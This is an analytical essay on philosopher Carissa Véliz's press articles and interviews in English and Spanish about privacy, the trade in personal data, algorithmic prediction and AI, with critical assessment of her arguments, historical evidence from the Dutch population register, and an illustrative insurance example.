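# Carissa Véliz's articles on AI, data and surveillance in the English and Spanish press

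## Where Véliz publishes, and Véliz's public role in Spain and Latin America

Carissa Véliz is a Mexican, Spanish and British philosopher who works on privacy, the ethics of artificial intelligence and public policy. She studied at the University of Salamanca and the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, then wrote her doctoral thesis, *On Privacy*, at Oxford. She is an associate professor at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a fellow of Hertford College. Most of her journalism draws on two books for general readers. *Privacy Is Power* (2020) calls for an end to the trade in personal data, and *Prophecy* (2026) treats forecasting, from ancient oracles to AI, as a way of gaining power over people. She also published an academic book, *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, in 2024.

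Outside the university, Véliz sits on the board of the Proton Foundation, according to the University of Oxford staff profile *Professor Carissa Véliz*. The foundation is the majority owner of Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email. The foundation's board also includes Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen. The profile also lists consulting work for businesses "from startups to Fortune 500 companies" and a place on the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group.

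### Personal data, machine learning and language models

The data economy, which Véliz also calls the surveillance economy, is the business of collecting, analysing and trading personal data, largely to sell targeted advertising. A phone, a website or a shop's loyalty card records what a person does. The firm behind it keeps the record or sells it to a data broker, which buys such records from many sources and combines them into profiles. Advertisers pay to reach people who fit a given profile, and others buy the same information for their own purposes. Véliz's *What Does Privacy Really Mean Under Surveillance Capitalism?* lists what companies and governments record: location, communications, internet searches, biometric information, social relations, purchases "and much more".

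Véliz told Sanz (2025), in *Muchos adolescentes ni siquiera alcanzan a imaginar cómo es vivir con privacidad* ("Many teenagers cannot even imagine what it is like to live with privacy"), that landlords in England and the United States hire data companies to look into prospective tenants. A landlord who rejects someone because of what the company finds need not give a reason. The applicant may have given up the decisive piece of data years earlier, in another setting, and has no easy way to connect it to the rejection.

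For the companies, the data is a commercial advantage. In the Harvard Business Review, Véliz credits the control of consumers' data with the dominance of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Facebook in online markets, and then describes a growing public backlash against surrendering it. (The article's example of a cyberattack, the 2017 breach at the credit agency Experian, names the wrong firm: the company that hackers breached that year was Equifax.)

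Machine learning turns stored records into predictions. In *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?* ("What is artificial intelligence?"), López de Mántaras and Brunet divide AI into two families. In knowledge-based AI, which began to develop in the late 1970s, people work out which concepts and facts they use to solve a problem and build a computer model of them. Data-based AI, which includes machine learning, starts from examples. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default, for instance, gives a program the files of past borrowers, with their income, address, payment history and loan outcome. The program starts with arbitrary weights for these items, compares its estimates with the actual outcomes, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The bank then enters a new applicant's details and gets an estimate, such as a 20% chance of default.

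That number is an algorithmic prediction, a computer's estimate of what a person will do or suffer, based on past data about that person and others. Roughly, it means that twenty in a hundred people with a similar file failed to pay. The bank cannot tell from it whether this applicant is one of the twenty or one of the eighty. According to *From Ancient Oracles to AI*, the University of Oxford's summary of the 2026 book, algorithms and statisticians now determine who gets a loan, a job, an apartment or an organ transplant. The two books therefore deal with two stages of the same process, since these algorithms learn from the records the data economy gathers.

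A language model is an AI system that developers train to continue text. They give it a passage, hide the next word, and have it assign a probability to every word that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the true next word a higher probability. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent text. To make a chatbot, developers usually add another stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well.

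In the summer of 2023, Véliz described the two stages of training a language model in *What Socrates Can Teach Us About AI*, an essay for the American magazine TIME. The first stage teaches the system which response is statistically likely. The second teaches it what people prefer, and people often prefer a good story to a dull fact. Véliz argues that neither stage aims at truth, and calls language models "the ultimate bullshitters". The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is persuasive but has no concern for whether it is true. Liars keep track of the truth in order to hide it, so others can challenge them and work out their motives. Véliz contrasts language models with Socrates. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi says that nobody is wiser than Socrates, who is puzzled and questions politicians, poets and artisans. He finds that they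 know less than they claim, and Véliz concludes that Socrates was the wisest because he knew the limits of his own knowledge. The essay proposes regulating AI as food, drugs and transport are regulated, since "no industry can regulate itself".

This was a fair account of how chatbots worked in 2023, but part of it is now out of date. The ChatGPT described in the essay had no information from after September 2021 and could not browse the internet, whereas chatbots now routinely search the web. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which rewards correct answers whether or not people like them. Véliz wrote that the response is never "I don't know". Some current models do decline to answer when they lack a fact, but confident mistakes are common enough that the criticism still applies in part.

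### The signed articles

Most of Véliz's articles that can be identified by title are in English, and most of them appeared in magazines. *A Sad Victory*, an early example of Véliz's style, is a post on Oxford's practical ethics blog about a documentary on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Véliz begins with the film and the game, and explains for newcomers that a player has about 200 possible moves at each turn in Go, compared with about 20 in chess.

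Véliz wrote mainly about privacy until around the time of the first book. In Agora, the New Statesman's philosophy column, Véliz argued that people with "nothing to hide" and people who fear hackers both wrongly treat privacy as a purely personal matter. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications, lists an article in The Philosophers' Magazine on privacy during the pandemic. In *We need to stop the data economy*, an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, Véliz argues that anyone who holds personal data should owe its subjects the kind of duty that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. Boston Review summarizes another article as arguing that knowledge of people brings influence over them, and that citizens can exercise democratic power only if their privacy is protected.

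Véliz's best-documented signed article in Spanish is *La privacidad como instrumento de resistencia colectiva* ("Privacy as an instrument of collective resistance") (Véliz, 2021), published in the yearbook of CIDOB, a research centre on international affairs in Barcelona. Véliz asks readers to imagine a master key to their bedroom, diary, medical data and letters, and to consider whether they would give copies to everyone they met. A footnote refers readers to *Privacy Is Power* for a fuller version.

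A second cluster of articles came with the 2026 book. The Institute for Ethics in AI lists among the launch coverage an Economist essay that likens AI to the oracle of Delphi, a theme Véliz had already approached in Wired. Véliz (2026) returned to surveillance in *The eye in your pocket*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon. Its subtitle contrasts pillows, which are made for comfort, with digital devices, which are made to track people. The essay appeared on 8 May, the day after the British edition of *Prophecy*.

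| Outlet | Language | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review | English | by 2020 | Companies and consumers' data |
| New Statesman | English | by 2020 | Privacy as a collective matter |
| The Philosophers' Magazine | English | 2020 | Privacy during the pandemic |
| CIDOB yearbook | Spanish | 2021 | Privacy as collective resistance |
| Wired | English | 2021 | Prediction and freedom |
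| Time | English | August 2023 | Language models and truth |
| The Economist | English | 2026 | AI as an oracle |
| Aeon | English | May 2026 | Devices built to track |

Véliz has also written an article for Big Issue North, a magazine that street vendors sell in the north of England. In September 2026 Véliz published an essay on the newsletter platform Substack about who deserves the blame when algorithms do harm. The magazine Liberties and the legal site Lawfare have contributor pages for Véliz that list no articles.

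A speaker biography from TEDxVitoriaGasteiz credits Véliz with articles in El País, the Guardian, the New York Times and the Independent, but gives no titles. El País has an author page headed "Artículos escritos por Carissa Véliz" ("Articles written by Carissa Véliz"), so the CIDOB article is probably not Véliz's only signed work in Spanish. For the Guardian and the New York Times, the only evidence is biographies.

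University publicity mixes what Véliz wrote with what others wrote about Véliz. The "recent media work" on the University of Oxford profile includes the Time essay, an op-ed Véliz published on 1 August 2023, alongside BBC and New Scientist news stories and an El País interview. The New York Times item in the 2026 launch list is a book review. The profile's figure of more than 300 pieces is a count of media coverage, so it doesn't show how many articles Véliz has written. Several of Véliz's articles also restate a book that was on sale at the time, so the number of outlets is a poor guide to the number of separate arguments.

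### The public role in Spanish

In Spanish, Véliz appears mainly as a speaker and interviewee. In September 2024 the Spanish magazine Ethic published *Carissa Véliz*, an interview by Toro Nader conducted through voice notes on the encrypted messaging app Signal. In the headline, Véliz says it is no coincidence that democracy has declined as digital technology has risen. The timing alone is weak evidence that one caused the other, so the claim depends on the account of data as power in *Privacy Is Power*.

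The conversation with Sanz followed in May 2025 in Telos, a magazine published by the foundation of the telecommunications company Telefónica. Véliz speaks there on a wider range of public questions than in the English essays, where she appears as a privacy specialist. She defends philosophy as a school subject, which Spain had been debating during its latest education reform, and urges young people to read on paper and to found their own companies instead of working for Google. In her view, digital technology involves surveillance because people designed it that way, not because it has to. She also refuses to put the whole burden of protecting privacy on individuals, who are already overworked, and would rather everyone had access to private email and to phones that respect privacy. Readers should know that Véliz has a board seat at Proton, which sells private email, although the thesis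 and the 2020 book show that she held these views on their merits long before anyone could attribute them to that role.

On 3 September 2025 Véliz gave a lecture in Mexico, "Entre la ética y la IA" ("Between ethics and AI"), for the Julio Cortázar chair at the University of Guadalajara. *Todos somos responsables del poder que le damos a la IA* ("We are all responsible for the power we give to AI") (Pérez Vega, 2025) reports Véliz's warning that people are handing life-changing decisions to algorithms without oversight from any government or international agency. Véliz told the audience that an algorithm feels nothing and so cannot be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. In the university's gazette, Anashely Elizondo Corres reports that Véliz also called on citizens to demand regulation from their governments, as earlier generations did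 for the car.

The same report quotes Véliz as saying that AI is designed to lie to us. This is hard to reconcile with the Time essay, where she used Frankfurt's distinction to argue that these systems do not lie, because a liar has to care what the truth is. Perhaps she meant that the designers are deceiving us, which would fit better with her denial that AI has moral agency.

The university's press dossier on the lecture contains three articles, but two are nearly the same text by the same reporter, one published by the university's own broadcaster and the other by the newspaper La Crónica. The gazette's page had 2,633 views by July 2026.

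Véliz's 2026 appearances followed the new book. RTVE's *Entrevista a la filósofa Carissa Véliz en el I Encuentro Internacional* (2026) is an interview of under four minutes by Spain's public broadcaster, dated 20 May, from the first international meeting on digital rights. Véliz talks about the meeting, the book and why digital rights matter. On 14 September the magazine Letras Libres published Krauze's conversation with Véliz about catastrophic predictions and the decline of learning, *Carissa Véliz* (2026), with the title "Me preocupan más los seres humanos que la inteligencia artificial" ("Human beings worry me more than artificial intelligence"). According to the programme for Hay Festival's *Carissa Véliz in conversation with Eduardo Rabasa* (2026), an event in the Mexican city of Querétaro, the book concludes that a free society needs better preparation instead of more predictions.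 Almost all the Latin American items in this record are from Mexico.

El País ranked Véliz among the world's ten most influential thinkers on technology, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's notice, *Professor Carissa Veliz named one of the world's most influential thinkers*. The list included Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The notice does not explain how the newspaper chose the ten. The ranking is good evidence of Véliz's standing with editors in Madrid, but much weaker evidence that any minister or regulator has acted on Véliz's work.

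Véliz sat on the group of experts that drafted a Digital Rights Charter for Spain's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, and on a Spanish Foreign Ministry advisory panel on technology and global order. She has advised the British and Spanish governments, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's profile, *Dr Carissa Véliz*. These posts show that she had access to government, but not which of her proposals the other experts accepted. The charter, which the Spanish government presented in July 2021, is not legally binding. Crediting Véliz with a change in policy would require a specific clause in a law or charter and a record that it came from her.

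## Privacy as a collective good and the call to end the trade in personal data

Véliz's most radical proposal in the press is a complete ban on buying and selling personal data. She has argued for it since 2020 in magazines with quite different readers, usually one part at a time. Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Data about one person exposes other people. Véliz made this case in the New Statesman in October 2019, on the ground that hardly anyone uses data about a single individual in isolation.
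2. Whoever holds the data gains power over the people it describes. In *Privacy During the Pandemic and Beyond*, the 2020 article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Véliz gives this as the reason why privacy matters.
3. That power undermines equal treatment and democracy. Véliz wrote in the Oxford Martin School piece that people now see different content, pay different prices and get different opportunities according to their data.
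4. Stored data tends to leak or be misused. In the same piece, Véliz calls every data point "a possible leak, a possible lawsuit".
5. So the trade in personal data should end.

The conclusion also assumes that ending the trade would remove most of the power and most of the risk. Véliz's description of the industry makes this doubtful. In the CIDOB yearbook, Véliz says that Facebook and Google do not, technically, sell their users' data. They keep it and sell the chance to influence the people it describes. A ban on sales would put data brokers out of business but leave two of the largest collectors with all the data they already hold, which is why Véliz also asks for several other measures.

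### From one person's data to power over many

In the CIDOB article, Véliz describes each person as a node in a network, somebody's daughter, neighbour, teacher or barber. An app that asks for a user's contacts, she writes, does so to collect data on the rest of the network. Genetic data is the clearest example, because a person who sends a saliva sample to a testing company also gives away information about siblings and children.

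Véliz's fullest example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy whose use of Facebook data became a scandal in 2018. In *Más sobre privacidad* ("More on privacy"), a reply to two critics in the Spanish legal journal Eunomía, Véliz (2021) reports that about 270,000 people supplied information about their personalities, and that through them the firm reached 87 million of their Facebook "friends". She says the firm used the resulting tool to analyse some 200 million Americans and picked out 3.5 million Black citizens whom it tried to discourage from voting. Véliz concludes that the 270,000 had no moral authority to share what they shared.

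This is strong evidence that some people's data exposes others, but weaker evidence of power, because Véliz cites no measurement of whether the effort to keep people from voting worked. She also wrote in 2020 that the firm had helped the Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, and repeated the link in the CIDOB article. Britain's Information Commissioner, who had examined the firm's seized records, reported in October 2020 that it had played no part in the referendum beyond early enquiries about UK Independence Party data.

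Véliz's CIDOB article combines two definitions of power. The philosopher Rainer Forst defines it as A's capacity to get B to think or do something B otherwise would not have. A supermarket with a loyalty card has this kind of power, because it learns what a customer buys and uses discounts to steer the next purchase. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the ability to carry out one's will despite resistance. Véliz's example is Google recording the location of Android phones after their owners had told it not to. Weber's kind is easier to prove because there is a refusal and a record of its violation, whereas nobody knows what the loyalty card customer would have bought without the discounts.

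Véliz argues that people in a democracy need privacy to vote without undue pressure, protest anonymously, associate freely and read what they like. A government that can see a protest forming can arrest the organisers beforehand. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, managed to keep files on only about a third of the population. In the Aeon essay of May 2026, Véliz adds that the engineers and businessmen who designed digital technology gave almost no thought to its effect on democracy, and calls surveillance and prediction the technology's "two original sins". She also writes there that spying on someone in the 1960s meant hiring a person to follow or bug them, whereas a spy now only needs to tap into data that phones and watches already collect on everyone.

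The claim about equality is less precise. Fairness sometimes requires treating people according to their data, as when a tax office charges by income or a hospital sees the sickest patients first. Véliz needs the narrower claim that companies sort people on grounds those people would not accept if they knew them. Her examples, in which applicants are refused a loan, a job or an apartment because of a file they never see, fit that claim well.

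### The toxic asset and the Amsterdam population register

Véliz calls personal data a toxic asset, something valuable that endangers both the people it describes and those who store it. The security expert Bruce Schneier had used the phrase for data in 2016. Véliz argues that individuals face identity theft, public shaming and discrimination, institutions face leaks and lawsuits, and societies lose equality and democracy. The comparison is appealing partly because a company that hoards data keeps the profit, while much of the harm from a leak falls on people who never chose to take that risk. In the Harvard Business Review, Véliz predicted that sooner or later every internet user would have a bad experience with data, such as a stolen card number or a hacked account.

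The phrase also has a financial meaning, which comes from the mortgage securities that banks could neither price nor sell in 2008. Experientia's *Democracy depends on it* excerpts an interview with Véliz that compares the subprime mortgage market with the automated auctions for personalised ads, and attributes both to the same designers.

On its own, though, the comparison supports regulating the trade in data rather than banning it, since governments let companies trade chlorine and pesticides under licence, with rules on storage and disposal. To argue for a full ban, Véliz instead compares data to votes, organs and the results of sports matches, which even very capitalist societies do not allow people to sell.

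Her main historical example is the Dutch population register. In *A ticking time bomb*, an Institute for Ethics in AI article on the 2020 book, Véliz says that the Dutch had kept careful records of religious affiliation before the war, and that the Nazis used them to find and murder some 73% of the country's Jews. In France, which for privacy reasons kept no such records, they killed about 25%. In her view, the Dutch were wrong to collect so much data and to have no quick way to delete it.

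In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. According to Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, hardly anyone refused, 160,820 people registered, and the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as Jews. Officials copied the answers onto the cards of the population register and then compiled a separate card index of Jews. One copy of this index went to the German agency that chose whom to send to Westerbork, the transit camp from which trains began leaving for the death camps in July 1942.

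Officials could also detect forged identity cards by checking them against the register. A resistance group around the artist Willem Arondéus, which made such forgeries, therefore attacked the Amsterdam office on 27 March 1943, eight months after deportations began. Anne Frank House's *The resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* puts the permanent loss at 15% of the data, but civil servants in contact with the resistance also used the confusion to add false entries. The occupiers executed twelve people for the raid, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*.

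The percentages are sound. In *The Netherlands*, an essay for the Anne Frank House, Griffioen and Zeller count about 104,000 dead out of 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands (74%), 25,000 out of 66,000 in Belgium (38%) and 80,000 out of 320,000 in France (25%). Historians disagree about the causes, including how much of the death toll the register explains. Croes reports that Johan Blom, whose work set the terms of the Dutch debate, gave the most weight to an efficient bureaucracy, above all near-complete registration and identity cards that were hard to forge, which is close to Véliz's view.

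Croes and a colleague, Peter Tammes, tested such explanations by matching wartime lists of Jewish residents with a book of the dead, town by town. Registration worked the same way everywhere, but survival ranged from 20% in the province of Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland. Croes concludes that registration made persecution easier but did not make it succeed. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German, and he wants historians to look more closely at how the German security police hunted people in hiding. The test is limited because a cause that operates equally in every town can raise the number of deaths in all of them without explaining the differences between them.

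Griffioen and Zeller explain the gap between countries mainly by who controlled the deportations. In the Netherlands, the German police ran them almost alone and used deception, such as temporary exemptions that they later withdrew, so fewer people fled in time. Networks for hiding people also formed late. In France, the Vichy government at first helped with the arrests, but from October 1942 it refused to continue them on a large scale. Record-keeping in the two countries also differed less than Véliz suggests. France had no pre-war register of religion, but officials completed a "Jewish census" in both zones of the country in 1941, according to an article on René Carmille in the statistics magazine *Significance*. Carmille, who ran the French statistics service, offered to process that census and then sabotaged the work, a story Véliz tells in *Privacy Is Power*.

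None of these historians estimates what share of the deaths the register caused, and Véliz's wording goes too far in attributing all of them to it. The case still shows that a murderous regime can inherit data that officials collected for ordinary administration. But nobody sold the Dutch register, so the case gives no particular support to a ban on trading data. It is evidence against collecting sensitive data and keeping it indefinitely, whether the holder is a company or a state.

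### The proposals and the law in 2026

Under the ban on trade, a shop could still record what its customers buy to run its business, but brokers and insurers could not buy that record. A ban on personalised advertising would go further, because it would also cover companies that use data without selling it. Advertisers would have to target pages rather than people, so anyone reading a cycling article would see an ad for bicycles. Véliz would also ban personalised content, which in her view splits the public into individual spheres with no common picture of the world.

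The fiduciary duty, modelled on what doctors and lawyers owe their clients, would apply to any personal data that companies still held. In Big Issue North's *Why don’t we just… take back control of our personal data?* Véliz describes analysts who learn that someone is prone to worry and show that person ads designed to trigger anxiety. This would breach a fiduciary duty, as it would if a therapist did it. She wants a complete ban on facial recognition, arguing that it strips people of anonymity at demonstrations. She also asks for minimum cybersecurity standards and recommends encryption and differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data.

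Véliz's advice to individuals is modest. She suggests changing default settings, refusing cookies, buying an ordinary kettle instead of a "smart" one, writing to a political representative, and asking companies to hand over the data they hold and then delete it. She also recommends privacy-friendly services such as the search engine DuckDuckGo. This advice favours companies like Proton, whose controlling foundation she now helps to govern. These habits are meant to protect other people as well as the user, and to put pressure on companies. If a company ignores a deletion request, a regulator can use the record of the request to punish it.

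No major jurisdiction has adopted Véliz's proposed ban on the trade in personal data, and most of the rules described here restrict only particular uses or buyers. In the European Union, companies may still buy and sell personal data if they have a legal basis such as consent. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from targeting ads at children by profiling them, or at anyone by using sensitive data such as religion or health. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has restricted the targeting of political ads. The EU's AI Act prohibits companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, and limits police use of live facial recognition in public places. In the United States, a 2024 federal law prohibits data brokers from passing sensitive data to China, Russia and other designated adversaries. From August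 2026, California requires brokers to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website.

### Medicine, free services and refusal

Véliz has given her fullest answer to the objection about research. In *Privacidad en un mundo digital* ("Privacy in a digital world"), the longer of the two comments in Eunomía, Turégano Mansilla (2021) worries that very strict protection could obstruct common goods such as health, transport planning and the detection of tax fraud. In her book, Véliz denies that medical progress depends on personal data. Turégano Mansilla lists her reasons: digital technology has promised more than it has delivered, there are ways to use data that reduce the risk to patients and compensate them, and some important advances may need no personal data. These reasons leave open what should happen with advances that do need identifiable records, and Turégano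 Mansilla suspects that Véliz treats privacy as an absolute value.

"De ninguna manera" ("By no means"), Véliz replies. Even the right to life has limits, she says, and patients have to tell doctors their symptoms. She accepts the use of personal data for public purposes if everyone involved consents and security is excellent. The holder must also use the data for nothing else, not share it, delete it afterwards, and reward the people it describes. She cites DeepMind, Google's AI company, as a counterexample. It obtained the records of more than a million British patients without their knowledge to develop a medical app that, according to Véliz, saved no lives. She adds that a ban on the trade in personal data would make it easier to share data with trustworthy institutions, because patients would no longer fear that it might be used against them.

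That last point is a good one, and the pandemic gave it some support. Governments wanted people to install contact-tracing apps, and Véliz argues that years of misuse had left the public too suspicious to cooperate fully. But her conditions are stricter than they look. If genetic data describes a whole family, then "everyone involved" includes relatives no researcher has asked. Deleting data after use would hamper studies that follow patients for decades or reuse old samples to answer new questions. Turégano Mansilla prefers to define researchers' duties so that privacy and research can coexist. Researchers would have to share the benefits fairly, be open about every use, and never disclose data to anyone who could harm the person, and discrimination would be punished. This would permit more research than Véliz's conditions, and it takes more account of her own premise that data is collective.

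Véliz briefly addresses services funded by advertising, writing that technology does not need the trade in data to work well because "the data economy is just a business model". This is true of the technology but leaves open who would pay for it. Véliz reports that Google's revenue rose by 3,590% in under four years after it launched its advertising system in 2000, which suggests how much money is at stake. Still, search ads can be based on the words a person has just typed, without a profile, so a ban on personalisation would probably cost a search engine less than a social network. In these articles, Véliz does not estimate the lost revenue or discuss users who could not afford a subscription.

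Véliz herself makes the best case that individual refusal can't change anything. In The Philosophers' Magazine, she argues that leaving Facebook or Google is hardly a choice, because it can cost a person friendships and professional opportunities, and because both companies track people who have no account with them. She also concedes that privacy-friendly rivals cannot compete on equal terms while everyone else is on the dominant platform. Individual privacy habits therefore make sense mainly as politics. Véliz holds that regulation will come only when the public demands it. Her best example is the video service Zoom, which planned to offer end-to-end encryption only to paying customers but gave it to everyone after public criticism, though this shows the effect of public complaint more than of individual refusal. She also says that about 92% of people have had a bad experience with privacy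 online. If so, such experiences have not been enough to end the trade in personal data.

### The dispute in Eunomía

In the journal's other comment, *Lo indecible de la privacidad contemporánea* ("What cannot be said about contemporary privacy"), Fernández Barbudo (2021) argues that Véliz remains inside an individualist tradition in which privacy is a wall around one person's freedom. He thinks it is still individualist to say that individuals enjoy privacy and institutions protect it collectively. He argues that because surveillance systems no longer centre on the individual, a theory of privacy should not either, and he doubts that theories that do can fully explain bias in AI. He also objects that the book's closing calls to action are all individual, when people need to turn a private discomfort into a political one.

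Véliz responds that she doesn't see what a "post-individual" perspective would add, and asks what the polis is if not a set of individuals. She argues that people who forget the individual forget each person's responsibility for society, and may also forget to protect people from the group. In her view, Cambridge Analytica harmed all American citizens by harming their democracy, and the remedy is to ban personalised propaganda and the trade in data.

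Véliz is right about the calls to action, since the book proposes bans and legal duties as well as habits. Turégano Mansilla makes a fairer version of the complaint, which is that the proposals to legislators come in the second-to-last chapter and the book ends on what readers can do for themselves. Fernández Barbudo has found a gap in the theory. A lender can turn down someone who has never shared anything unusual, solely because of patterns in other borrowers' files, and a complete ban on the trade in personal data would not stop a bank from doing this with its own customers' records. But his comment offers no remedy that a legislator could write into law.

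The dispute over words matters more than an English reader may expect. Spanish speakers long translated "privacy" as *intimidad*, and Fernández Barbudo remembers people correcting him when he said *privacidad*. Turégano Mansilla uses both words, but with different meanings. *Intimidad* is the inner realm of thoughts, doubts and wishes that a person may never express, while *privacidad* covers what people do and share with chosen others. The distinction lets her explain what is new about data analysis, which can infer a preference that someone has told nobody and so reach the *intimidad* that no eavesdropper could.

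Véliz prefers everyday usage and cites the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy, which defines *intimidad* partly as close friendship. For her, *intimidad* is the trust between people who are close, and *privacidad* is a kind of bubble that protects a person from the gaze and pressure of others. Friends give up some privacy towards each other to become intimate, and need privacy from everyone else to stay intimate. On this view, a person always has or lacks privacy in relation to someone. This fits her argument about power, which depends on who knows what about whom.

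But the reply does not answer two of Turégano Mansilla's further conclusions. The first is that more privacy does not automatically mean more equality. Feminist writers have shown that the private sphere often hid abuse and dependence, so people were not equals there even before the data economy intruded. The second is that knowing personal details is only part of the power at issue. The rest belongs to whoever controls the opaque system that collects and processes the data. She compares this system to the one in Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man cannot find out what he is accused of. If she is right, ending the trade in personal data would have to go together with a right to see and contest automated decisions, which the book, in her reading, only touches on.

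Véliz bases her whole argument for privacy on the ideal of liberal democracy. In Mexico, a reviewer of the Spanish translation objected that naive liberals refuse to commit to any concrete idea of the good. A collective project needs such an idea, or its members cannot agree on what to do. Véliz can reply that citizens with very different values all have reason to want a secret ballot and safe demonstrations. That probably answers the objection in the case of personalised propaganda. It is a weaker answer for medical records, because people who agree on democracy still have to decide how much privacy they would give up for better treatment.

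## Prediction as a form of power over people

Véliz criticizes the trade in personal data for what it lets companies know about people. Her other main argument in the press is about companies using that knowledge to predict how each person will behave and treating that person accordingly. She made this argument in a 2021 Wired essay, "If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?"

NAB Amplify, a website for broadcasters, quotes the essay at length. Véliz writes that respecting people partly means recognising that they can change themselves and their circumstances. A company that decides in advance what someone will do, and acts on it, denies that person the chance to prove it wrong. Véliz compares this with the old theological problem of how anyone can be free if God already knows everything that will happen. She also thinks belief in free will is valuable to society, because people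 treated as mere products of circumstance come to feel powerless. She uses Facebook as an example of how a prediction can make itself true. When Facebook predicts that a post will go viral, it shows the post to more people, and the post goes viral.

In April 2026 The Economist published the essay that the Institute for Ethics in AI lists as "AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news". By then Véliz had shifted her attention from the people whose futures are predicted to the people who make the predictions. She explains the comparison in *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), an episode of the Lawfare podcast. In ancient Greece, people could justify a decision by saying they had consulted a priestess. After Christianity ended this practice, officials who had neither divine right nor votes needed another justification, and Véliz says they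 drove much of the development of statistics to provide one. "We use numbers when we don't trust people," she says, and she sees technology companies as the latest prophets to do so.

Véliz also widened what she counts as prediction to include the public forecasts of technology executives and the output of language models, which predict the next word. Including language models stretches the term, because a guess about the next word in a sentence is not a forecast about anyone's life, and nobody is refused a loan because of it. Her complaint that chatbots have no regard for truth may be right, but it is separate from her complaint about predicting people's lives.

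In her 2026 articles, Véliz usually makes three claims together: that predictions about people are never facts, that acting on a prediction can make it true, and that people who issue predictions gain power over others. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true where another is false.

### Forecasts and facts

Véliz holds that "facts, by their very nature, belong to the past", so even a scientific prediction is at best an educated guess. She adds that many predictions only look like descriptions. She borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, a sentence people use to do something rather than describe it. For example, an official who pronounces a couple married marries them by saying so. Similarly, Véliz argues, someone who says that it will rain tomorrow is really saying "take your umbrella".

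A reviewer in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) gives the counterexample that it already seems true that two plus two will equal four tomorrow. Véliz can set arithmetic aside, since her subject is what people will do, and there is a respectable tradition of thinking that claims about such events are not yet true or false. Aristotle asked whether it is already true or false today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and some philosophers still answer that it is neither. But a bank doesn't need to settle that question, since it only needs to know how often borrowers with similar files default.

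A forecast of that kind can be accurate overall even when the outcome for each individual is uncertain. A weather service that gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days has done well if it rains on about 70 of them. A command can't be scored for accuracy in this way. People also take an umbrella only because they think the forecast is probably right, so its influence depends on how well it describes the weather. Véliz accepts much of this in practice. She checks her weather app every day, and when McBrien asked why people couldn't both predict and prepare, she said she encourages them to do both. She also praises AI that predicts how molecules will interact, because it can narrow the search for new antibiotics and scientists then test the promising candidates in a laboratory.

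Whether a statement is a fact has little to do with how much power it gives. The facts in the Dutch population register gave the German occupiers terrible power over the people in it. A horoscope isn't a fact, but it gives the astrologer no power over a reader who ignores it. In *Prophecy* (2026), a podcast conversation with Green, Véliz tells how the Greek philosopher Thales foresaw a good olive season, took control of the olive presses and made a fortune by renting them out. Thales could not have been certain, but he made his money by being right. So even if no prediction is ever a fact, it doesn't follow that predicting is a way of taking power. To show that it is, Véliz needs evidence about who acts on the prediction and who controls the outcome.

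### Insurance, with invented figures

Insurers have traditionally relied on averages. *The Social Consequences of Algorithmic Forecasting* (2022), a research memo from the European University Institute, points out that nobody has 1.4 children, but the figure makes sense for a whole population. Algorithmic insurance is meant to give each customer a separate risk profile. In Wired, Véliz warned that "you are increasingly paying your own way". In Privacy Guides' *Interview with Carissa Véliz, Author of "Privacy is Power" and "Prophecy"* (2026), her interviewer told her that many people would like that, since someone who runs every day may not want to pay for a smoker.

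Suppose 100 people each face a possible loss of £1,000 in the coming year. The figures are invented and leave out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Group | People | Chance of loss | Expected number of losses | Pooled price | Individual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 20 | 40% | 8 | £100 | £400 |
| Lower risk | 80 | 2.5% | 2 | £100 | £25 |

The insurer expects ten losses totalling £10,000 and collects £10,000 under either system. With individual pricing, each higher-risk person pays £300 more and each lower-risk person pays £75 less.

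If the loss is flood damage, charging a household £400 rather than £100 does not make a flood more likely, so the prediction is not self-fulfilling. The forecasts can also be accurate estimates of risk even though about 12 of the 20 people who pay £400 will have no loss. Véliz's complaint becomes stronger as the forecasts improve. An insurer that knew which ten people would have a loss would charge them £1,000 each and everyone else nothing, which would no longer be insurance. Véliz says that insurance makes sense because nobody knows who the unlucky ones will be. Her objection to individual pricing therefore can't be that predictions are uncertain.

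Véliz's argument has to rest on fairness, and she makes a good case on those grounds. She says much of a person's health depends on genes, air quality and other things beyond anyone's control. She adds that bearing a risk alone can ruin a person, and that when enough people are ruined, society suffers too, as it did after the bad mortgages of 2008. The argument is weaker where people choose the risk. Charging £400 to drivers who speed seems much fairer than charging it to people with an inherited illness, even if the forecasts for both groups are equally accurate.

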